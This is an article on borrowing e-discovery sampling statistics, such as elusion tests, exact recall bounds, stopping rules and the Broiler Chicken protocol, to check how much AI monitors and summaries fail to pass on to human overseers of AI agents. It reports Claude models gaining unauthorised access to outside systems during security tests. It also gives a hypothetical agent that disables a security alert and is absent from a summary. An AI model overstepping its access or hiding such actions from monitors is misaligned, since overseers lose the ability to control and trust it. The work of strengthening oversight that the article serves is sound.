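# Statistically validating AI summaries that human overseers rely on

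## What overseers receive from AI, and what it means to check it

Statistical validation of AI review is a family of methods for estimating how much important material a machine failed to pass on to the people who rely on it. In the basic version, people read a small random sample of what the machine set aside and use it to estimate how much important material the rest could contain. Lawyers developed these methods for lawsuits with more documents than anyone could read. Overseers, meaning people who must judge a system, an organisation or a body of records and rely on AI output to do so, now face the same problem.

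An overseer might be responsible for 100,000 records of work by AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each record holds one agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the commands it ran. There are too many for the overseer to read, so a second AI system goes through them, flags 1,000 and writes a one-paragraph summary of each. The overseer reads the summaries, opens the few records that look worst and then judges the agents.

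*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI developers have disclosed about how they review their own agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those after further automated filtering and AI summarisation. OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from tests that OpenAI had staged.

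### Lost records and lost facts

The flagged list and the summaries fail in different ways. The list comes from triage, in which a machine selects which items a human will see. If triage misses an item, no human sees any part of it.

Anthropic described a loss of this kind in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. To find such cases quickly, the company had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agent found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it selected. The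 wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring to the extent that the first pass was reliable, because Claude did not review the remaining 472 million or so transcripts.

A summary leaves out some of the facts in the record it covers. Suppose an agent spends six hours moving a database and, in the fourth hour, switches off a security alert that keeps interrupting it. A summary that reports a completed move and lists the passed tests may contain no false sentence and still leave out the disabled alert. This is an omission, a fact that belongs in the summary but does not appear there. The overseer knows that 99,000 records went unread and can read some of them, but may not notice an omission because the summarised record looks complete.

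### How lawsuits came to rely on machine review

In civil lawsuits in the United States and most other common-law countries, each side must hand over the documents that the other side properly requests. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that courts can punish a party for producing too little or for burying relevant documents in irrelevant ones, though the law requires only reasonable and proportionate effort. For a long time, junior lawyers read everything. In tests of document review that Oard and Webber cite, reviewers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour, so a million documents would take at least 40,000 hours. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a RAND survey in which review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Keyword searches reduced the number of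 documents to read, but nobody could be sure what the searches had missed, and as company archives grew, even the filtered sets became too large to read.

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, is document review in which software predicts which documents are relevant. In the oldest form, lawyers label a training set and the software learns from it. Once its predictions match the lawyers' labels on a separate set of documents, training stops and the software scores the whole collection. In the continuous form, the software keeps learning from each decision the reviewers make and moves the remaining documents most likely to be relevant to the front of their queue, with no set point at which training stops. The newest form replaces the trained classifier with a large language model. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what is relevant, the model classifies each document, and the lawyer revises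 the prompt until the results agree well enough with human labels. Much of the early case for TAR came from *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which reanalysed a public trial and found that two TAR teams had done better than exhaustive human reading would have. Courts in several countries have since accepted the practice. But *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), by the same two researchers, points out that most of the other TAR methods in those trials did worse. Vendors were also soon relabelling older products as TAR.

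So the label guarantees nothing, and lawyers have to measure each review by its results. Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, argue that the same sampling and statistics work whether the classifier is a trained model or a prompted one. Relativity has an interest in courts accepting that view, but the argument is sound, because a test that compares what the classifier returned with what it should have returned does not depend on how the classifier works. This is also the main reason to think such tests might work for AI triage in oversight.

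### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

Suppose somebody knew the truth about each of the 100,000 agent records. Of these, 500 are relevant, meaning they should have reached the overseer.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for the overseer | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Discard pile | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Whole collection | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the process delivered, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Precision is the share of delivered items that are relevant, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 0.5%. It depends on the records, not on how well the machine performed. The discard pile is everything the machine did not pass to a human, and elusion is the share of that pile that is relevant, here 200 of 99,000, or about 0.2%.

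The machine missed two in every five relevant records, yet its elusion was only 0.2%. Elusion can be low even when recall is poor because it is a fraction of the discard pile, which is very large and mostly irrelevant, whereas recall is a fraction of the few relevant records. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents in which elusion is 5% and recall only 55%, and they describe reading one as the complement of the other as a common error. Oard and Webber point out that where relevant documents are rare, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion. In the table's collection, a machine that flagged 1,000 irrelevant records and missed all 500 relevant ones would have an elusion of about 0.5%.

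Elusion also depends on decisions unrelated to the machine's skill. If someone added 900,000 routine log files to the collection and the machine correctly discarded them all, elusion would fall to about 0.02%, but the overseer would still be missing the same 200 records. An elusion figure therefore means little without the size of the discard pile and the number of relevant items already found.

High precision can make a search seem more complete than it is, because precision is the one measure that a reader of the flagged list can see directly. In a classic 1985 study by the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a real case about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of what was relevant. Sampling of the unretrieved documents indicated that they had found only about 20%. Precision was 79%, so nearly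 four out of five documents they retrieved were relevant, but they couldn't see the relevant documents they had missed. Grossman and Cormack conclude from the study that people often mistake high precision for high recall. An overseer could make the same mistake when most of the problems on a flagged list are real.

### What a random sample adds

In practice, nobody knows the table's middle row, because filling it in would mean reading the whole discard pile. In an elusion test, people estimate it by reading a random sample of the pile and counting the relevant items. Random means that every item in the pile has the same chance of selection. Without that, the sample supports no inference about the rest. OpenAI said, for instance, that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels. This is useful to know, but those interactions are not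 a random sample, because employees report what they happen to notice. If the monitor and the staff overlook the same kind of behaviour, the monitor will still have flagged everything the staff reported.

Even a random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so the range calculated from it may miss the true figure. The confidence level describes how often the method would succeed over many samples. At a 95% level, if people drew many random samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure.

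An overseer usually cares only about how bad things could be, and a one-sided bound gives an upper limit on the share of the discard pile that is relevant. If people read 300 randomly chosen discards and find nothing relevant, for example, they can put that limit at about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 99,000 records is 990, more than three times the number of relevant records that reached the overseer, so the triage could still have missed most of the relevant records.

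### How far the likeness goes

The case for borrowing the lawyers' tests rests on an analogy. The records that an AI system filters out before an overseer sees them resemble the documents discarded in a lawsuit, and so do the facts that a summary omits from each record. If the analogy held in both cases, people could sample the discarded records and the omitted facts to set an upper bound on each loss. They would need both bounds because the losses compound. Grossman and Cormack show this for a lawsuit in which keywords select documents and reviewers then label them. If each step keeps 70% of the relevant documents it receives, only 49% remain. Similarly, an overseer whose triage passes 70% of the relevant records, and whose summaries include 70% of the important facts in them, learns about half of the important facts in the relevant records.

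The likeness is close for whole records, which can be counted, stored, and opened and judged one at a time. Even there, lawyers have to decide what counts as one item, since an e-mail that merely agrees to a proposal cannot be judged without the message it answers. Facts are harder to count, because a record does not come with a list of them and their number depends on how finely someone divides the text. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes one way to get such a list. Its prototype automatically extracts single facts, or "nuggets", to help a user compare or refine AI summaries, and it was used on nine transcripts of sworn testimony averaging about 3,760 lines each. This makes the discard pile inside a record, meaning the facts a summary leaves out, roughly countable. But it also adds another automated step, and a fact that the extraction misses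 will never be counted as an omission.

The tests also depend on three things that a lawsuit supplies, the first of which is a fixed collection. The parties agree on whose files to gather, from which dates and of which types, and recall is then measured only within that collection. Oard and Webber warn that relevant documents can fall outside it, but both sides know its boundaries. The boundaries of an AI developer's records can be much less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that until April 2026 a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous content on platforms where some 50,000 people conversed with Anthropic's models. Flagged traffic went to no reviewer, and even a perfectly random sample of the review system's logs would have contained none of it.

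Lawyers also work from a written definition of relevance, which is the other side's request. Under the American federal rules, a document counts if it answers the request, even if it matters little to the case. People still disagree about individual documents, but they are all interpreting the same request. An overseer of AI agents often wants to hear about anything alarming, which is a much vaguer standard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason this may be hard to fix: developers build agents to be flexible across tasks, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand. An overseer should probably write a definition anyway, but it will tend to describe the failures people already expect.

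Finally, the party that asked for the documents has a reason to object. It cannot see the collection, but it can dispute the method, ask for a sample and take the matter to a judge. The lawyer on the producing side must also certify that the inquiry was reasonable. A company that reviews its own agents may have no such opponent. An outsider can make a difference. Anthropic, for example, came across its missing transcripts in August 2026 while assembling material to share with METR, an outside organisation with which it later agreed an independent investigation.

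## How a random sample limits what the machine can have missed

The 1% limit from 300 irrelevant discards comes from a short calculation. Suppose a share η of the discard pile is relevant. One random draw is then irrelevant with probability 1 − η, and n draws are all irrelevant with probability (1 − η)^n. If η is 5%, the chance that 300 draws are all irrelevant is about one in five million. If η is 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Somewhere between these values of η, 300 irrelevant draws become too unlikely to attribute to chance.

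To settle where, people choose δ, the risk they will accept of setting the limit too low. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Solving (1 − η)^n = δ then gives the zero-miss bound:

η = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 300 draws this comes to 0.99%. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would be clean.

The bound is always slightly below ln(1/δ)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is close enough for most purposes. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

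The formula can also be solved for the sample size. To rule out a share ε, people need ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) clean draws, rounded up. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) lists the sample sizes in the second column below. The third column applies them to the 99,000 discarded agent records from the earlier example.

| Relevant share to rule out | Clean draws needed at 95% confidence | Relevant records that could remain among 99,000 discards |
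|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 4,950 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 990 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 495 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the pile, so a clean sample of 299 rules out a 1% share whether the pile holds 99,000 records or 99 million. But an overseer cares about the number of missed records, which for a given share grows with the pile. In the example, the machine delivered 300 relevant records, so even a clean sample of 598 discards would show only that recall was at least 38%.

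A clean sample is also more likely than it seems. The machine in the example missed 200 relevant records, two-fifths of the total, yet 55% of random samples of 300 discards would contain none of them. An overseer who concluded from a clean sample that nothing was missed would be wrong more often than not. The bound avoids this mistake because it allows for up to 1% of the discards being relevant.

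### When the sample contains relevant items

If the sample contains k relevant items, people look for the largest share q at which a count of k or lower would still turn up with probability at least δ. The probability of k or fewer relevant items in n draws is

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The result is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. For k = 0 it reduces to the zero-miss bound. With 300 draws, a single relevant item raises the 95% limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

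An "exact" bound fails with probability at most δ, whatever the sample size. Approximations based on the bell curve lack that guarantee and work poorly when relevant items are few, as they usually are in a discard pile. But the exact bound is often slightly higher than it needs to be.

The binomial formula treats the draws as independent, as though readers put each item back before choosing the next. In practice nobody wants to read the same record twice. If M items in a pile of N0 are relevant, a sample of n different items contains exactly i relevant ones with probability

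C(M, i) · C(N0 − M, n − i) / C(N0, n)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The bound is the largest M for which the probabilities of 0 to k relevant items still add up to at least δ. The two methods nearly agree when the sample is small relative to the pile, but differ noticeably when it takes up much of the pile. If someone has read every discard, the hypergeometric bound equals the number of relevant items found, while the binomial bound still adds a margin for uncertainty.

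Both bounds take the labels as correct, so they come out too low if the people who label the sample overlook relevant items.

### Why flagged items cannot supply the answer

Reading the discards is dull work, since nearly all of them are irrelevant. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that people can't learn about the misses by studying only what the machine delivered.

The proof applies to any method that uses labels on flagged items only and returns an upper limit on what the machine missed. It compares two possible worlds in which the flagged items have the same labels. In the first, the machine may have missed nothing. In the second, every discard is relevant, so the machine missed the entire discard pile. The method receives identical data in both worlds, so it must return the same limit in both. To be right 95% of the time in the second world, it must return a limit at least as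 large as the whole pile 95% of the time, and so it does the same in the first. The only limit it can guarantee is therefore the size of the pile, which is known without any labels. The proof also covers methods that analyse the unlabelled text of every discard.

Anthropic's staff may learn a good deal about flagged transcripts from the 50 or so they read each week, but reading these doesn't put an upper limit on how much the monitors missed.

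The result applies to methods that must work whatever the truth is. People can say more if they assume something about the discards. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimate how many relevant documents are left unread by adding up the classifier's probabilities of relevance for all the unread documents. This needs no extra labels, and in their tests it came close to a range of recall targets. But it requires that about 10% of the documents scored at 10% are relevant, and so on up the scale. They concede that such assumptions rarely hold exactly. A classifier that has never learned to recognise some kind of relevant document will give it a low probability, so the estimate is least trustworthy for the documents that matter most here.

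Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how many discards any audit has to include. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out m or more relevant items in a pile of N0. Start with a pile that contains nothing relevant, and then hide m relevant items in it at random. An auditor who reads T discards has at most an m·T/N0 chance of hitting one of them. An auditor who hits none has the same evidence as someone auditing the original pile, and must reach the same verdict. To pass clean piles with probability at least 1 − β, while passing piles with m hidden items with probability at most δ, the auditor therefore has to read on average at least

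(1 − β − δ) · N0/m

discards when the pile is clean. It doesn't help to choose each item in the light of the ones before, because every item so far has been irrelevant. Labelling all the flagged items doesn't help either. A plain random sample needs about ln(1/δ) · N0/m clean draws, roughly three times the minimum if β and δ are both 5%. That leaves little for a cleverer design to save.

This makes it hard to rule out very rare events. Anthropic's search for security incidents left about 472 million transcripts that Claude did not review. To rule out 100 or more missed incidents among them at 95% confidence, people would have to read about 14 million random transcripts and find no incidents. By the theorem, any design would require reading at least about 4 million. Getting below that minimum requires knowing something about where the incidents can be. Anthropic relied on such knowledge in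 its first pass, which looked for signs of internet access.

### From missed items to recall

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter flags 30,000 and discards the other 70,000. To make a statement about recall at 95% confidence, they need two separate bounds, so they allow each a 2.5% risk of failure.

People label 300 random discards and find nothing relevant. The zero-miss bound with δ = 0.025 is 1.22% of the pile, or about 855 sentences. The hypergeometric calculation lowers this to 853.

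Recall also depends on how many relevant sentences the filter delivered. People label 500 random flagged sentences, and 100 are relevant. The natural estimate is 20% of 30,000, or 6,000, but the sample may have been lucky, and the hypergeometric lower limit is 4,983. Recall is at its worst when the filter delivered as few as possible and missed as many as possible:

4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 0.854

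So recall is at least 85%. The next table repeats the calculation for samples with one or two relevant discards. The missed counts come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the recall figures follow from them by division.

| Relevant items among 300 discards | Most the filter can have missed | Best estimate of recall | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 100% | 85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 96% | 79% |
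| 2 | 1,668 | 93% | 75% |

The last two columns, estimated and guaranteed recall, are easy to confuse. With one relevant sentence among the sampled discards, the filter probably found about 96% of the relevant sentences, but the audit guarantees only 79%. People who need a guarantee should expect to need either a filter whose actual recall is well above the guaranteed level or a larger sample. In this example, the extra labels should go to discards. Finding no relevant sentences in 1,000 discards, rather than in 300, raises guaranteed recall to 95%. Reading all 30,000 flagged sentences instead, and confirming 6,000 relevant ones, would raise it only to about 88%.

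The example is a comfortable one because relevant sentences are common, at around 6% of the collection. Keep the same 300 clean discards, but suppose the filter delivered only 300 relevant items. It could still have missed 853, and guaranteed recall falls to 26%. In general,

recall ≥ 1 − (largest missed share of the collection) / (prevalence)

If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection, the machine may have missed up to half of the relevant items.

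Estimating recall directly also takes a lot of labeling when prevalence is low. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall with a margin of error of five percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. At 1% prevalence, people would have to label around 38,500 documents to find that many. For the agent records, where prevalence is 0.5%, they would have to label 77,000 of the 100,000, so sampling would save little work compared with reading them all.

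### A real audit with a clean sample

Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped the papers that introduce or update tests for large language models. Wang started with 1,153,355 preprints from January 2022 to August 2026. A simple classifier ranked each month's papers using their titles, abstracts and subject categories, and passed on roughly the top 15%. A language model then screened the abstracts and read the full text of the papers that passed. The final collection contains 14,767 papers. Wang checked 100 of them and found that 99 belonged there.

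Wang also checked a random sample of 200 of the 980,323 papers that the first classifier dropped, and found none that belonged in the collection. Many projects of this kind never sample their discards. By our calculation, the zero-miss bound for 200 clean draws is 1.49%, or about 14,600 of the dropped papers. The classifier could therefore have missed about as many benchmark papers as the whole project found.

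The figure is approximate because Wang drew 40 papers from each year rather than 200 from the whole pile. Benchmark papers were still scarce in 2022 and 2023, so the 80 papers from those years were unlikely to include one, and the true limit is probably somewhat higher. Later steps could also have missed eligible papers. Wang checked 50 of the 131,525 papers that the language model had rejected based on their abstracts and found none eligible. By the same formula, this step could have missed up to about 7,600. Of 100 papers checked from a third pile of 25,079 undecided cases, one was eligible.

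The classifier probably lost fewer than 14,600 eligible papers. It dropped the papers that looked least like benchmark papers, and may well have missed only a few hundred eligible ones. That is a reason to trust the classifier, but it doesn't depend on the sample. Wang fairly says that the checks do not prove that omissions are negligible or establish end-to-end recall. To show that the first step kept at least 90% of the eligible papers, Wang would have needed about 1,800 random draws from the first pile with no eligible papers among them.

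### How a sample stops counting as evidence

All these guarantees require people to settle how the machine selects items before anyone looks at the audit labels. Suppose a random sample of 300 discards from the pile of 70,000 contains six relevant sentences. That is 2%, so the filter probably missed about 1,400. The developers study the six, add a rule that catches them and run the new filter. The sample now contains no misses, and anyone who applied the formula again would conclude that the filter had missed at most 853. But if the new rule catches only those six and a few close copies, nearly 1,400 relevant sentences are still in the pile.

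Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow people to use audit labels in this way, as long as they then treat those labels as design data and certify the new filter on fresh ones. Their rule applies even when the developers learn only that a filter passed or failed, since they can also learn something about where the misses are from that result. A team can easily break the rule by accident, for example by revising a prompt until it does well on "the validation set", which makes that set a training set.

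Fresh labels solve only part of the problem. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice among lawyers. The team reviews documents until it seems to have found most of the relevant ones, then samples the unread remainder. If the sample contains nothing relevant, the review ends. Otherwise, the team adds the sample to the software's training data, continues reviewing, and later draws another. Each sample is new, but because the team stops at the first one that passes, that sample is more likely to have missed relevant documents by chance.

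A pile in which 1% of items are relevant has a 5% chance of passing a test with 299 draws. If the team tests the same pile ten times with a new sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%. In a real review the software may improve between tests, so the effect is usually smaller, but the confidence level is then unknown. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) describes the same bias when people test a series of classifiers as the training set grows and stop once one meets the target.

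Teams retry so often partly because the test is strict. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm (2017) compares the sample sizes needed to estimate recall and to run a test that passes only if the sample contains nothing relevant. Estimating recall takes about 400 documents divided by the prevalence, and the test takes about 12 divided by the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that means 40,000 documents for the estimate and 1,200 for the test. But Dimm warns that a review is likely to fail the smaller test even when its recall is adequate. If a review has found 90% of the relevant documents, a sample of that size will contain 1.2 of the missed ones on average, and it will contain none only about 30% of the time. Dimm proposes a test in several planned stages, which avoids the bias that retrying introduces.

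A team can also plan for retries by dividing the total risk of error among them in advance. It might allow a 2.5% risk in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half as much again in each later round, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To rule out a 1% share, the first round then takes 368 clean draws, and each later round takes about 69 more than the one before. The increase is modest, but the plan requires a new sample every time.

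Choosing among several versions of a filter works in much the same way. In another of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, three versions flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection. The team fixes all three beforehand, gives each a third of the risk and labels 300 discards from each, all of which turn out to be irrelevant. The missed items then make up at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection respectively. If the target is 1%, the team can pick the version that flags 30%, because the bounds hold for all three at once. With ten versions and a limit of 1% of the discards, it would need 528 irrelevant draws per version, instead of the 299 needed for a single version. The team can avoid these extra draws if each version flags everything the previous one did and more, and the target is also fixed beforehand. It then tests the versions from broadest to narrowest, stops at the first failure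 and keeps the last version that passed.

### Rules for when to stop

In a continuous review, where the software keeps learning, the team has to keep deciding whether to go on. A natural approach is to label a random sample of the collection at the start and track how many of the sample's relevant documents the review has found. If the sample contains 50 relevant documents and the target is 80% recall, the team would stop when the review finds the 40th.

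Lewis and colleagues show that this rule falls short of the target recall on average. In their simplest example, the target is 50% and the sample contains n relevant documents. In a large collection, recall at the stopping point then averages half of n/(n + 1), or about 45% when n is ten. The average shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but Yang and colleagues note that even an unbiased estimate would leave the review below target about half the time.

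Lewis and colleagues devised a replacement, the first valid rule for continuous reviews that works with any sample size and any recall target. The team works out beforehand how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must find, and stops when it reaches that number. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the review must find 45 of 50 sampled relevant documents, even though 80% of 50 is 40. If the sample contains 457, it must find 380. With 14 it must find them all, and fewer than 14 are not enough. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean sample of discards. If recall is only 80%, the chance of having found all 14 is 0.8^14, or 4.4%, but for 13 it is 5.5%, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The rule avoids the bias of repeated testing because the team never adjusts the required number to the results.

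Lewis and colleagues found only one valid rule in use for such reviews before this, which Cormack and Grossman had proposed. Under that rule, a review stops when it has found all of ten randomly drawn relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall for it. Lewis and colleagues calculate that it guarantees about 74%, but users can't choose the recall target. Because valid rules were lacking, the model agreement of the US Justice Department's antitrust division covered only reviews in which training ends before the main review begins.

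Using the smallest possible sample usually means more reading overall. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of a news archive and counted every document that people had to read, including those in the sample. For one topic, the longest of 100 simulated reviews required 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. A review that has to find every relevant document in the sample may run almost to the end of the collection before it reaches the last one. But finding relevant documents at random also takes a lot of reading. Only 0.5% of the agent records are relevant, so a sample with 30 relevant ones would need about 6,000 records. An overseer could read that many, but not every week.

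Ordinary significance tests lose their validity when the data influence the decision to stop, which *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to certifying AI systems step by step. A test that remains valid whenever people stop lets them check the results as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such a test as a series of bets against the claim being tested.

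Suppose an auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that at least 1% of a large discard pile is relevant. Each irrelevant draw multiplies the money by 1.008, and each relevant draw cuts it to a fifth. If exactly 1% of the pile is relevant, this is a fair game, and if more is relevant, the auditor tends to lose. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. So once the auditor has 20 dollars, they can reject the claim at 95% confidence, however often they looked along the way. This takes 373 draws if none are relevant, compared with 299 for a fixed sample. Each relevant draw adds about 200 more but does not end the test. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the same trade-off in medicine, where a conventional schedule of looks can detect an effect with less data if researchers know in advance when they will look.

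The extra 74 labels seem worthwhile for an overseer who samples discards every week with no fixed end. The auditor still has to set the stakes before seeing the labels, and a bet on one filter provides no evidence about its successor.

In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) doubt that recall is the right target. They count the rule from Lewis and colleagues among those that certify recall, but object that it ignores the effort needed to reach it. They would have people continue only while the next document is worth more than the effort of reading it. Its value depends on how likely it is to bear on the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, their approach generally balanced costs and benefits better than recall targets did, given the costs they assumed for mistakes.

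A related experiment suggests how much reading this could save. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) used 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, each with a set of published studies. Their better method stopped once the evidence put a test clearly above or below a threshold. For false-positive rates, it read only 31% of the relevant studies on average but reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 97% of the time. For sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test detects, it read 42% and agreed 93% of the time. It saved 85% of the screening for false-positive rates and 74% for sensitivity. A version of Cormack and Grossman's rule with five target documents read 99.9% of the relevant studies and agreed almost always, but saved only a third of the screening.

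These savings are possible in medical reviews because every study of a diagnostic test measures roughly the same quantity, so after a dozen studies the next one rarely changes the answer. Records of agents' misconduct are not repeated measurements of one quantity, so an overseer who has read a dozen harmless records still knows little about whether the thirteenth shows an agent disabling a security alert. To justify stopping early, the overseer would need some other reason to think that the unread records resemble the ones already read.

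## Which documents the sample must cover

A sample supports conclusions only about the set of documents it came from. In a continuous review, lawyers usually sample the documents nobody has read. But reviewers can miss relevant documents too. If the software shows a reviewer a relevant e-mail and the reviewer marks it irrelevant, the other side never receives it, and no sample of unread documents can reveal the mistake. Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether such mistakes matter enough to change the test.

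### What the elusion formula assumes

By the end of a continuous review, the collection has split into three piles: documents that reviewers marked relevant, documents that they marked irrelevant, and documents that nobody read. Lawyers who rely on the elusion test alone sample only the unread pile. They then estimate recall as

R / (R + U · e)

where R is the number of documents marked relevant, U is the number unread and e is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

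Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company, attacks this formula in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for an association of e-discovery specialists. The formula assumes that reviewers were right about every document they marked relevant and every document they marked irrelevant. Errors of either kind make recall look better than it is. Forrest gives a hypothetical collection of five million documents:

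| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the pile | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the unread sample alone, estimated recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%. (Forrest's table misprints the total as 530,000, but the calculation correctly uses 605,000.)

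Nearly all of the fall in the estimate comes from the middle pile. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents wrongly marked relevant would lower the estimate from 76% to 74%. With 2,000 draws in the elusion sample, the 95% range around the first estimate is about 70% to 81%. More draws would narrow that range but wouldn't correct the estimate.

Forrest's hypothetical reviewers recognised only 225,000 (43%) of the 525,000 relevant documents they read. Real reviewers may not be much better. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which human reviewers' recall was about 50%, 52% and 59%. Even if Forrest's reviewers had recognised 70% of the relevant documents they read, overall recall would have been only about 61%.

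### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known alternative is a protocol from *In re Broiler Chicken*, an antitrust case in an Illinois federal court. Maura Grossman wrote it as special master, a specialist whom a court appoints to manage part of a case. Magistrate Judge Gilbert made it binding on the parties in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018).

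1. Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it divides the collection into the three piles.
2. It draws 500 random documents from those marked relevant, 500 from those marked irrelevant and 2,000 from those unread.
3. It combines the 3,000 documents into one validation sample and removes every sign of which pile they came from or how anyone marked them.
4. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000. This lawyer is the reference reviewer, the person whose judgements count as correct when the party calculates recall.
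5. The party scales up the count from each sample to the size of its pile.
6. It gives the other side the recall estimate, a table of the labels, and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it had not already handed over, apart from legally privileged ones.

The recall calculation is the one in Forrest's example, which uses the same sample sizes:

recall = found / (found + wrongly marked irrelevant + never read)

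Here, "found" is the size of the first pile times the relevant share of its sample, and the other two quantities are calculated the same way from their own piles. A relevant document in the sample therefore counts for more if the party sampled a smaller share of its pile. In Forrest's example, each relevant document in the sample represents 500 documents in the first pile, 1,500 in the second and 2,000 in the third.

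Mixing the samples also changes what the reference reviewer expects to find. Only 2% of the documents in Forrest's elusion sample are relevant, so someone reading them would soon expect to find nothing relevant. In the combined sample, 23% are relevant, and the reader cannot tell which documents someone else has already rejected. But the order lets a party choose a reference reviewer who worked on the original review, and that person cannot see the earlier markings but may repeat the same mistakes.

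Under Gilbert's order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not by itself establish one. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. If many important ones remain, the party continues the review and repeats the validation. The order requires only a best estimate of recall, with no lower limit, and does not account for retries. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding where documents were lost than to guaranteeing a limit on how many were lost.

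The protocol also applies when people have read every document without software. There is no unread pile in that case, so the party draws 2,500 documents from those marked irrelevant.

However, the order's sampling method depends on the collection being complete. If a party has used keywords to choose which documents to collect for review, documents without a match are in none of the three piles. Grossman and Cormack later recommended sampling them as a fourth pile. If the keywords, the software and the reviewers each keep 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, recall is 34%, but a sample of the three piles would give an estimate of 49%.

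### What the courts in Insulin Pricing and Uber decided

Other courts have borrowed from the Broiler Chicken protocol. In a peanut farmers' antitrust case, the *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia opens its requirements in nearly the same words. But judges don't automatically impose the strictest test when the two sides disagree about which to use.

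In April 2025, a court hearing a case about insulin prices issued the clearest ruling against excluding documents that people have read from the sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), the plaintiffs wanted the sample drawn from all documents subject to technology-assisted review (TAR). Express Scripts, which manages prescription-drug benefits, proposed an elusion set that excluded documents that had gone through quality control. Magistrate Judge Singh ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol and sample the full set.

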